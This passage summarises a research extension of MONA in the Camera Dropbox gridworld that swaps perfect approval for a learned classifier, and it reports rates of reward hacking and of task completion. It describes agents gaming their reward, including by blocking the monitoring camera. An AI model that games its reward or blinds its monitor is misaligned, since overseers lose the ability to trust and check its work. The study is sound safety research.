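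In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval in this gridworld with approval from a trained classifier. In the published results for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the agent never hacked and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributes the low completion rate mainly to too little training, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, because an agent that has barely learned to push one box into the hole may not have had time to learn how to block the camera.
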